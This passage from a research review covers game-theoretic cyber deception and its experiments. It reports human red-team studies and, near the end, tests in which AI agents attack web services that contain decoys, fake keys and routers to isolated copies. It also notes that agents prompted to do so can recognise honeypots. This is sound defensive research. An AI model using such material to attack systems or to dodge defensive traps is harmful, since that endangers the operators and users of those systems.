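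In a small example, the system moves at random to one of two positions. The defender then chooses between two actions. One leads to the goal and the other to failure, and which is which depends on the position. An attacker that knows all the sensors can jam the one that distinguishes the positions. If the defender hides that sensor and the attacker needs one step to react, the defender reads it once, picks the right action and is certain to reach the goal.

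Udupa and colleagues first find the situations from which the defender is certain to succeed after revealing the sensor. The defender then plays towards one of these situations while behaving as the attacker expects. They prove that a defender that wants certain success never gains by acting unexpectedly before it uses the sensor.

In a larger test, the defender crosses a network of 25 points with five sensors, one of them hidden. The defender can read three sensors at a time, and the attacker can jam one.

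| Attacker's delay in steps | Starting points from which success is certain | Share of uncertain starting points that the hidden sensor makes certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 25% |
| 2 | 12 | 25% |
| 3 | 15 | 50% |

Hiding the sensor achieves nothing if the attacker can react at once. A designer should therefore estimate both how long the secret is likely to last and how long attackers would take to build a countermeasure.

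### Showing the attacker false payoffs

An attacker may know every available action but misjudge their payoffs. *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (Gould and Vamvoudakis, 2025) models a deceiver that knows the true payoff table G and shows its victim an altered table G + D. Each column represents one of the victim's actions, and the absolute values of the changes in each column can total at most a budget Δ. The victim then chooses the mix of actions with the highest guaranteed payoff in the table it sees.

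In this invented example, an attacker can gain 6 from server 1 or 4 from server 2, and the defender can guard only one of them. Attacking a guarded server gains nothing. The table gives the attacker's true payoffs, with the altered figures for a budget of 1 in brackets.

| | Attack server 1 | Attack server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard server 1 | 0 | 4 (shown as 3) |
| Guard server 2 | 6 (shown as 7) | 0 |

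With the true table, the attacker has a 40% chance of attacking server 1 and gains 2.4 on average. The altered table makes server 1 look more valuable, so the attacker expects the defender to guard it more often and attacks it only 30% of the time. The defender can then guard server 2 every time and lose only 1.8 on average. With a budget just above 2, the defender can make server 1 appear to yield slightly more than 2 even when guarded, and server 2 slightly less than 2 even when unguarded. The attacker then attacks server 1, which looks better whatever the defender does, so the defender guards it and loses nothing.

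These gains depend on predicting the attacker. Gould and Vamvoudakis prove that a deception that must work against any response gains nothing over honest play. The attacker might happen to choose the right mix for the true table and get at least 2.4 whatever the defender shows it. A defender that always guards server 2 also risks a large loss, because an attacker that recognizes the deception will attack server 1 and gain 6.

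A victim that suspects deception does no better than one that trusts the table. Whatever mix of options it chooses, the worst lie within the budget lowers its payoff by exactly Δ. Because the loss is the same for every mix, the best choice doesn't change, and the wary victim plays just like the trusting one. This holds only if the victim prepares for the worst case, since an attacker that knows from experience how defenders usually lie could correct for it.

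Gould and Vamvoudakis tested their methods on 100 random games with five actions per player, and the average gain rose with the budget. Finding the best deception exactly soon becomes too slow as games grow, but a faster method based on linear programs still produced some gain. Their calculation assumes that a victim with several equally good options picks the one that suits the deceiver. This assumption is common in models of commitment, but the deceiver can do much worse if the victim chooses differently.

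### Attackers who usually choose well

Quantal response is a model of imperfect choice in which better actions are more likely but never certain. In the usual version, the attacker chooses action *a*, with expected payoff U(*a*), with probability

e^(λU(*a*)) / Σ e^(λU(*a*′)), summed over all its actions *a*′.

When λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random. As λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best action. When λ is 2, the attacker is about 7.4 times as likely to choose an action as one worth 1 less.

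If the attacker makes small errors, a commitment that leaves it nearly indifferent between its actions can fail. In the earlier game with modes Up and Down, a defender that commits to Down slightly more than half the time earns about 2.5, because the attacker slightly prefers Right. But an attacker that makes errors plays Left almost half the time, because its preference for Right is so small.

| Defender's odds of Down | Payoff against a perfect attacker | Payoff if λ is 5 |
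|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 79% | 2.2 | 2.1 |

If λ is 5, the best policy is to commit to Down 79% of the time. This gives up 0.3 against a perfect attacker to gain 0.6 against an imperfect one.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Beyond Best Response*, using model networks of 8 and 16 machines with published vulnerabilities. The defender announces the odds of placing a decoy on each machine, and the attacker chooses a target. Rahman and colleagues compared a plan made for a quantal attacker with the standard plan for a perfectly rational one. They tested every combination of six assumed values of λ, six true values, two networks and two ways of scoring the vulnerabilities. The quantal plan did better in all 144 cases, even when its assumed λ was far from the true one.

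The size of the advantage is less clear. On the larger network with the newer scores, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points and averaged 0.19, or about a quarter of one percent of a total of about −77. In a separate test of 25 parameter settings, Rahman and colleagues report gains of 46 to 175%, even though those 25 include the standard settings. They rescaled the payoffs for each setting, but this doesn't obviously explain so large a difference. The margins in points are probably more reliable, and Rahman and colleagues call them modest.

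Most of the advantage comes from how the two plans treat ties. The standard plan leaves the attacker indifferent between five machines and assumes it will attack the one that hurts the defender least, for a payoff of −76.92. A quantal attacker divides its attacks evenly between the five, and the defender gets about −77.4. In general, the standard plan overstates the defender's payoff by the difference between the best and average payoffs over the tied targets. With the older scores, nine targets tie and the defender's payoffs on them range from −63 to −92, so the plan predicts −63 but the defender gets only about −80. A company with many near-identical servers should therefore check what happens if the attacker picks a different server from the one the plan assumes.

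Rahman and colleagues also kept one quantal plan fixed and tested it against 18 attackers, most of which followed other rules. It did better than the standard plan against 12 attackers, roughly the same against two and worse against four. Those four attackers all put most or all of their weight on the single best target, and the losses were between 0.12 and 0.24 points. The quantal plan gained up to 1.08 points against an attacker that broke near-ties in the way most harmful to the defender.

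A more rational attacker isn't always more dangerous. On the smaller network, the defender's best payoff was −47.3 against a nearly random attacker (λ of 0.1), −51.2 against one with a λ of 0.5, and close to −48.9 against a nearly perfect one. Rahman and colleagues suggest assuming a λ of 5 when there are no data. But their game has only one round, so the attacker never learns from its errors.

### Attackers who misread evidence

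Some attackers choose sensibly but update their beliefs badly. Yang and Zhu's attacker follows Bayes' rule during planning, but they also simulate two biases in the live phase. An attacker with confirmation bias moves only part of the way to the belief that Bayes' rule gives:

new belief = *w* · old belief + (1 − *w*) · Bayesian belief,

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. An attacker with base-rate neglect ignores what it believed before and judges by the latest observation alone:

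new belief in θ is proportional to π_D(d | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, d, a, θ).

The table applies these formulas to the constructed example. The attacker starts at even odds, the defender acts the same way in both modes, and every attempt fails.

| Failures in a row | Belief in the decoy, Bayesian | Confirmation bias, *w* = 0.5 | Base-rate neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
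| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Yang and Zhu simulated each kind of attacker 200 times in the company network, with ten stages, two mode switches and *w* set to 0.5. The defender earned the most against attackers who neglected base rates, less against those with confirmation bias, and the least against Bayesian attackers.

The formulas suggest why. With base-rate neglect, the attacker's belief in the decoy never rises above 0.78, even after a hundred failures, so a window of belief superiority with a threshold of 0.8 would never close. But this formula handicaps the attacker much more than actual base-rate neglect would. People who neglect base rates give too little weight to how common decoys are, whereas this attacker also forgets everything it has seen since it arrived. The formula for confirmation bias is also too broad, because it slows the attacker's response to all evidence, while the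 actual bias should mainly affect evidence against what the attacker already believes. The ranking therefore compares a forgetful attacker with one that is slow to update, and it may not carry over to people with the actual biases.

Which bias helps the defender also depends on what the defender wants. With the payoffs from the opening example, an attacker leaves when it puts the probability of being on a production server below one third. After five successes and one failure, a Bayesian attacker still puts that probability at about 97% and stays, while an attacker who neglects base rates puts it at 22% and leaves. This suits a company that wants to protect a real server, but a company trying to study intruders in a honeypot would lose them after a single failure.

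The simulation also assumes that the defender knows which bias the attacker has. It therefore estimates how much the defender gains from a known bias, but does not estimate how much the defender would lose by guessing wrong.

### Secret designs and secret draws

One objection to these policies is that several of them stop working once attackers read about them. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have held that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A company that relies on attackers not knowing about its hidden sensor breaks this rule, and could lose its advantage through a former employee or a single published incident report.

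A mixed strategy also has a key, which is the result of the random draw. In the model by Rahman and colleagues, the defender publishes the odds of each decoy placement and hides only where the decoy is. The coin toss in the two-address game works the same way.

This answers the objection only for policies that rely on mixing. Hidden actions, false payoff tables and switches timed for a particular bias still depend on the attacker not knowing the design. The draw is also much weaker than a good cryptographic key, because an attacker can guess a coin toss half the time and may learn the result from what happens next. Its main advantage is that the company can replace it cheaply after a leak, whereas a new hidden sensor takes time and money.

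Ferguson-Walter, Fugate and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theory for Adaptive Defensive Cyber Deception*, mention pilot studies suggesting that decoys work at least as well when attackers know about them. They also expect any fixed deception to wear off as attackers get used to it. A company should therefore start with a policy it could safely publish, and add secrets only where it could withstand their exposure.

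### Computing the loss if the attacker knows the policy

A designer can work out that loss by extending the best-reply test used earlier to check computed policies.

1. Write down the policy as the company will run it, including the odds of each mode, the disguises, the defender's behaviour in each mode and the rule for switching. Leave out the results of random draws.
2. Compute the defender's average payoff against the attacker that the policy assumes. Call it A.
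3. Keep the policy fixed and tell the attacker all of it, including any hidden actions and the true payoffs. Let the attacker update by Bayes' rule, choose its best reply and break ties against the defender. Call the defender's payoff K.
4. Compute the payoff of the best policy for a defender whose attacker knows the policy. Call it S, for safe.
5. The loss if the attacker knows the policy is A − K. In a zero-sum game, the policy can beat the safe one only if the share of attackers that know it is below (A − S) / (A − K).

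The third step is easier than solving the game because the defender's policy is fixed and only the attacker has choices to make. In a long intrusion, the attacker still has to plan over both its position and its belief about which system it faces.

| Policy | A | K | S | Loss if known | Largest share of attackers that can know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing scissors against someone unaware of it | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
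| False payoffs with a budget of 1 | −1.8 | −6 | −2.4 | 4.2 | 14% |
| Cheapest of three machines as bait | −1 | −7 | −5 | 6 | 67% |

The bait loses the most against attackers who see through it, but it gains so much against the others that it remains worthwhile with the highest share of such attackers. The false payoffs save only 0.6 compared with safe play, so their benefit disappears if one attacker in seven sees through them.

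The third step is worth repeating for an attacker that also knows the result of the draw. In the two-address game, learning the result raises the attacker's payoff from 2.5 to 10, so the company in that game should focus on protecting the result and drawing again after any suspected leak. A defender using Yang and Zhu's playbook can't do either, because the playbook involves no random draw.

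## Testing hidden modes on people and on AI agents

A designer can calculate how much a policy would lose against an attacker that knows it. Finding out how many attackers know the policy, and what those who only suspect it will do, takes experiments. Researchers have run a few with professional hackers and, more recently, with AI agents.

### What a good test compares

Defenders often add deception alongside other improvements. A company that replaces a leaked password with a fake one sets a trap, but it also fixes the leak. If the thefts stop, the fix alone may be the reason. A fair test therefore needs a control group of attackers who face the repaired system without the trap.

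It also needs some attackers who have heard that deception may be in use and some who haven't, both with decoys and without them.

| Compare | With | To measure the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness left open | Weakness removed | Ordinary hardening |
| Weakness removed | Weakness removed and decoys added | Deception |
| Decoys, no warning | Decoys and a warning | Suspicion that is justified |
| No decoys, no warning | No decoys but a warning | Suspicion alone |

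None of the studies described below makes all four comparisons.

Researchers should also record which system attackers believe they face, preferably as a probability and several times during the attack. An attacker may fail because it trusted a decoy or because it lacked the skill to break into anything, and designers can learn nothing about hidden modes from the second kind of failure.

Finally, an experiment needs to give attackers something to lose. In the opening example, an attacker withdraws from a suspicious server because it would lose 5 by attacking a honeypot. If nobody gets caught in an experiment and a decoy wastes only a little time, even a very suspicious attacker has little reason to stop.

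### Red-teamers among decoys

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the largest of these experiments on people. More than 130 professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to attack their own networks, each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network of 50 machines. For about half, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but resisted every exploit. About half received the warning "There may be deception on the network."

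In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results for 123 participants. EternalBlue, which appears in the table, is a well-known Windows exploit that worked on several of the real machines.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
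| Successful exploits reported (average) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines (average) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successful exploits (p = 0.011, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if decoys had no effect). The test statistic corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23, so individual results varied a great deal within each group. The share of participants who took valuable files fell from 21% to 10%, which is just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine, so a defender watching those alerts would have had an early warning in every case.

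Of the commands that included a machine's address, 52% had the address of a decoy. Since half of the machines were decoys, this is about what one would expect from people who could not tell decoys from real machines.

Some of the effect may come from the size of the network. In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter (2022) explains that the team considered replacing half of the real machines with decoys, keeping the total at 50. The team added decoys instead, because companies use them that way and because every group then had the same real machines to attack. No group faced 50 extra real machines of no value. Whether the effect comes from size or deception may not matter to a company deciding whether to install decoys, but it matters for the theory, because extra machines delay an attacker even if it holds no false belief about any of them.

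### What the warning did

Among participants who faced decoys, those who were warned aimed exploits at twice as many decoys as those who weren't (3.4 against 1.7, p = 0.004) and set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think many of these participants went looking for the deception. Warned participants were also less willing to log in to decoys. Only 11 of the 30 tried, compared with 22 of the 30 unwarned participants.

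Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys had the most effect when attackers knew about the deception. As part of their evidence, they report that 53% of participants with neither decoys nor a warning tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 25% of those with both. They give p = 0.0034 for this difference, but their test statistic of 4.48 corresponds to about p = 0.034, which is weaker evidence. For lack of space, they also leave out most comparisons that were not significant, so the full results are probably less consistent than the published ones.

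A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect. Reported exploits fell from 8.4 to 4.8, but attacks with EternalBlue hardly changed. Warned participants took longer to target their first real machine (175 minutes against 129), but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.072), and the warned group in that comparison included people who faced decoys.

The idea that suspicion alone slows attackers rests mainly on an earlier pilot, which Ferguson-Walter also describes. A three-person red team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart.

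| Occasion | Decoys present | What the team knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Nothing | 83% of exploits went to decoys, which were 19% of the machines |
| 2 | Yes | That there were decoys | The team grew cautious and changed targets but could not identify the decoys |
| 3 | No | A false report that there were decoys | The team spent a lot of time looking for decoys and never concluded that there were none |
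| 4 | Yes | How the decoys worked, from the user guide | The team avoided detection, but only by using slower, older methods |

By the third occasion, real decoys had already fooled these three people, so they had good reason to take the report seriously. The Tularosa participants had no such experience. Their simulated network also lacked the odd, badly configured machines that a nervous attacker on a real network can mistake for traps. Suspicion alone may therefore work better on real networks than it did in the larger study, but one team without a control group is weak evidence for that.

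The study's results on belief are consistent with its results on performance. At the end of the first day, participants described whether they thought there had been deception, and two raters scored the answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Decoys changed participants' beliefs more than the warning did. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report an average score of 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without. The average was 3.21 with the warning and 2.58 without, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.125).

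The warned participants were more suspicious but not more accurate. According to Ferguson-Walter, those who faced decoys misidentified 45% more machines than unwarned participants did. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes, reporting that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

The participants were red-teamers, not criminals, and more than half of them usually spend a week or longer on a job. They faced no live defenders and risked nothing by making their activity easy to detect. A separate experiment called Moonraker used false responses on the machines themselves instead of decoys on the network. There too, fewer people completed their task, and those who did took longer.

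On the second day of the Tularosa study, the team quietly added decoys for some participants and removed them for others. This is close to a test of changing the mode between visits, but the team had not finished analysing the data by 2022.

### A preference for the sure thing

Schlenker and colleagues' method for choosing disguises assumes that an attacker picks the option with the highest average payoff. In *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception Using CyberVAN*, Aggarwal, Thakoor and colleagues tested an adapted version of the method on 30 people, most of whom had practical cybersecurity experience. In each of five rounds, participants scanned 12 virtual machines, then chose one machine and one exploit. They scored between 2 and 15 points if the exploit matched the machine's true configuration, and no points otherwise.

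Each participant had a table showing how many machines of each true type had each look, which is what the model's powerful attacker knows. Half of the participants faced the optimal disguises and half faced random ones. Those facing the optimal disguises succeeded more often (p = 0.10) but earned fewer points (p = 0.43), and neither difference was significant. The difference in points was about 0.3 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 180 people in each group instead of 15, so the experiment was too small to show whether the optimal disguises work better than random ones.

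Many participants avoided gambles. In a sample network from the experiment, a typical gamble involved five machines that looked like FreeBSD systems, three worth 6 points and two worth 5. The better exploit worked only on the three worth 6, so it averaged 3.6 points. In the first round against the optimal disguises, the most popular choice was a machine that was certain to yield 2 points, even though it had the lowest average payoff. In every round but one, participants earned less than an attacker maximising its average would have.

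A defender facing such people might benefit from leaving a low-value machine undisguised, as a sure but small reward. The optimal method does not count this as a benefit, because it guards against an attacker that would ignore the low-value machine. But the stakes were tiny (2 points were worth 20 cents), and any success counted towards the total. An intruder who needs one particular database has less reason to settle for a machine that is easy to break into.

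### Traps designed around biases

Yang and Zhu used formulas to give their simulated attacker biases. They were also on the team that tried to provoke biases in real people for *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Sixty-one skilled participants each had two eight-hour days to break into a simulated company network of 38 machines, 13 of them on the route to the most valuable data. For 41 of the participants, the team planted "triggers" on the network. One was a group of accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator rights, meant to exploit base-rate neglect. Another was a note with a password that promised a quick way forward, meant to exploit loss aversion.

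The clearest result is that the triggers wasted participants' effort. Participants in the second trigger group aimed 49.5% of their commands at machines on the route, compared with 67.8% in the control group (p = 0.003), a difference of nearly one standard deviation. The control group also got further into the network, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495), and most participants in the study never got past the second of 12 levels. Participants who met triggers set off more intrusion alerts on an early machine (p = 0.038), so the triggers made them easier to detect as well as slower.

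These results are good evidence that planted files and accounts divert attackers, but much weaker evidence that biases are the reason. Even a perfectly rational attacker who finds a password will usually try it, because trying it takes little effort. The control network contained no planted items, so the experiment can't separate the effect of bait designed around a bias from that of ordinary bait. A third group facing the same number of plain decoys would have made that comparison possible.

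The definition of bias is also unsettled. For the password note, Beltz and colleagues count rushing to use the password as loss aversion, but they built their software for inferring biases from behaviour on the assumption that loss-averse attackers prefer less risky actions.

In Yang and Zhu's simulation, the defender gained more from base-rate neglect than from any other bias. In the experiment, 13 people in one trigger group encountered the fake administrator accounts, and 9 interacted with them. But the accounts did not measurably change how much participants used administrator accounts overall, or how soon they first tried to gain higher privileges. The data so far therefore provide little support for the simulated advantage.

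Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, published the participants' keystrokes, working notes, personality tests and hourly reports, which in the later rounds cover their reasoning and mood. Other researchers could use these to track how a person's suspicion changed from hour to hour, which isn't possible with the single rating at the end of a Tularosa day.

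### Fake credentials and AI agents

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, November 2026) separated the effect of a trap from the effect of fixing a weakness, this time with AI agents as the attackers. They attacked a mock service that held synthetic records and had a flaw that leaked a real access key.

In an exploratory run, Ghifiardi left the leak open and placed decoys elsewhere on the service. A model with 9.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, found the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. It did the same in a second session where the decoys adapted to the attacker. These sessions show that an agent with a working route to its goal can bypass decoys, though two sessions are too few to generalize from.

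Ghifiardi then moved the trap to where the leak had been. A model with 4 billion parameters attacked each of three versions of the service 20 times.

| Version of the service | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaks | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The middle row shows that removing the leak was enough on its own to prevent every theft. The fake key let the service identify the attacker and block it for 15 minutes.

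However, the design could not have revealed a preventive effect, because removing the leak left no thefts for the trap to prevent. Real systems usually have other undiscovered flaws, and cutting off an attacker at its first mistake might stop it from reaching them. Testing that would require a service with a second, harder flaw. Ghifiardi also told the agent where to look for a key and where the records were, so the test measured how the agent used a known weakness, not whether it could find one.

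Traps like this rely on legitimate users never touching a fake asset. Ghifiardi found an exception in a run with several agents. A legitimate agent using the 4-billion-parameter model had the correct key in its instructions, but it picked up and used the fake one and lost access. In another run, a legitimate agent using the larger model saw the fake key and left it alone.

Even rare mistakes of this kind could make most alerts false alarms. Suppose that 95% of attacking agents and 5% of legitimate ones use a fake key, and that one client in a hundred is an attacker. About five alerts in six would then concern legitimate clients. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse. In a separate test on a cloud server, an alert from a honeypot cut off the attacker within about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

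### Moving an attacker to a copy

Another study from November 2026, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* by Roh, Ryu and colleagues, describes a defense that redirects the attacker while leaving the weakness in place. Before any attack, two AI agents read a web application's source code, predict where an attacker might strike, and plan lures such as fake pages and fake credentials. A router then watches each client. If a client takes a lure or attacks one of the predicted weak spots, the router sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application that holds a fake secret.

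One attacker was Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. The other was ARTEX, an open-source attack framework running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Criminals and spies had used ARTEX in real intrusions earlier in the year. The attackers had to exploit known flaws in web applications without being told what the flaws were. The first 40 tasks came from an existing benchmark, and Roh and colleagues built another 20 that were not used to design the defence. The table shows how many real applications each attacker compromised.

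| Attacker and tasks | No deception | Fixed plan | Plan with live additions and stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the fairest test, because the designers developed their plan by observing Claude on the original 40 tasks. Each attacker tried each task only once per version, and nine of ARTEX's 40 tasks under the fixed plan have no valid run. The zeros are therefore compatible with true success rates of up to 11% on the original tasks and 17% on the new ones.

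ARTEX's exploits still worked, but in 61 of its 120 runs against the deceptive versions, it broke into the copy while the real application stayed intact. The router usually identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in under half a minute, and the copy then handled more than 90% of its traffic in a typical run. In this report's terms, the defender changed the mode in the middle of the game, and the attacker mostly carried on as before.

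Roh and colleagues did not compare using the copy with blocking the attacker. A router that can recognise an attacker after six requests could also refuse to serve it, which might have protected the real applications just as well. Unlike blocking, though, the copy can give the attacker false secrets. In 30 of those 120 runs, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine, including 20 in which it had no working exploit. Claude never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, but the two attackers had different instructions and the team captured their answers differently.

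After each run with deception, the team checked for false alarms by running a program that followed ordinary links. The router treated it as normal in 115 of 117 cases and as suspicious in two, and never sent it to the copy. This is only partly reassuring, because the program didn't log in, search or upload anything as real users do. It also used a separate connection, so the router never had to separate its requests from the attacker's. The router never moves anyone back from the copy, so a customer sent there by mistake would keep using a fake service until somebody noticed.

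Neither attacker was trained or instructed to detect this kind of deception, beyond being asked to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents prompted to look for known honeypots can often recognise them. The test results may therefore be too favourable to the defender, especially as more capable models than those tested were already available when the studies appeared.

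### What people and AI agents have in common

Placement matters for both people and AI agents. Ghifiardi's agent passed by decoys that were off its route, and people in the first GAMBiT experiment rarely encountered some of the triggers for the same reason. The GAMBiT team moved those triggers to busier parts of the network, much as Ghifiardi moved the fake key to the site of the leak.

Human attackers and AI agents also both reveal themselves early, usually before they compromise anything real, but a defender has much less time to act on the warning when the attacker is an agent. Tularosa participants took 12 to 21 minutes on average to reach a decoy, while ARTEX typically took 20 to 27 seconds to identify itself. A human analyst could respond to an alert about a person, but an alert about an agent needs an automatic response, which makes false alarms more harmful.

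A person or an AI agent that spots one decoy can still misjudge other items. The Tularosa participant who identified some decoys became too suspicious and also rejected real machines. The agent ARTEX remained too trusting. In five runs, it described one item as a decoy but reported another planted secret as genuine in the same document.

Some effects on people may not occur in AI agents. When exploits failed in the pilot, the red team blamed its own typing or its tools before it suspected the machines. In the Tularosa study, participants who faced decoys without being warned about them saw nearly three times as many failure messages from EternalBlue as any other group, apparently because they kept retrying, although this difference was not significant. The studies of AI agents did not look for similar effects.

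Agents can also share what they learn more completely than people do. All of ARTEX's runs used the same stored memory, and in 147 of 176 runs its tools returned records from other tasks. Roh and colleagues treat this as a problem with the experiment, and found that the protection of the real applications remained significant when they excluded tasks with records of the same security flaw. It is also a warning for designers, because agents with a shared memory closely resemble the single returning attacker in the long-run theory.

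### How the theory's assumptions hold up

Many of the models assume that the attacker starts with some prior probability of deception. People can hold such a belief, and a false one can last. On the pilot's third occasion, the team could not be sure that decoys were absent, because a good decoy looks like a real machine. Its general suspicion was therefore reasonable, but it wrongly labelled particular real machines as decoys with great confidence. The Tularosa warning changed belief too little to show that a defender can set the prior with a one-sentence warning. Nobody has tried this with AI agents, since Roh and colleagues gave the same advice to be sceptical in every version of their test.

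The evidence that suspicion slows an attacker is at most suggestive. Warned participants in the Tularosa study tended to reach real machines later but decoys sooner, so they seem to have spent the time investigating instead of waiting. For an AI agent, the effect depends on its budget. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, six agents shared a computer and had three minutes, and all five attackers ran out of time without triggering the defence. With a larger budget, the same agents might have lost nothing by checking everything twice.

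None of these experiments properly tests whether attackers follow Bayes' rule. The Tularosa participants believed more in deception when decoys were present, which is the right direction, but a single rating can't show whether they changed their beliefs enough. Their repeated attempts against decoys aren't clear evidence of bad reasoning either. A properly patched machine also resists the same exploit every time, so after the first few failures, another failure is weak evidence about whether the machine is a decoy.

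AI agents would make a proper test much easier, because a researcher can replay the same events to the same model many times. Suppose three groups of agents are told that 10%, 50% or 90% of the servers are decoys. Each agent then sees one attempt fail, and that attempt was 3.5 times as likely to fail on a decoy as on an ordinary server. By Bayes' rule, the groups should now estimate the probability that they face a decoy at 28%, 78% and 97%. If all three groups gave similar answers, they would be neglecting the base rate, and if their answers hardly moved from the starting figures, they would be underreacting to the evidence. The researcher should also check whether the agents act on the beliefs they state.
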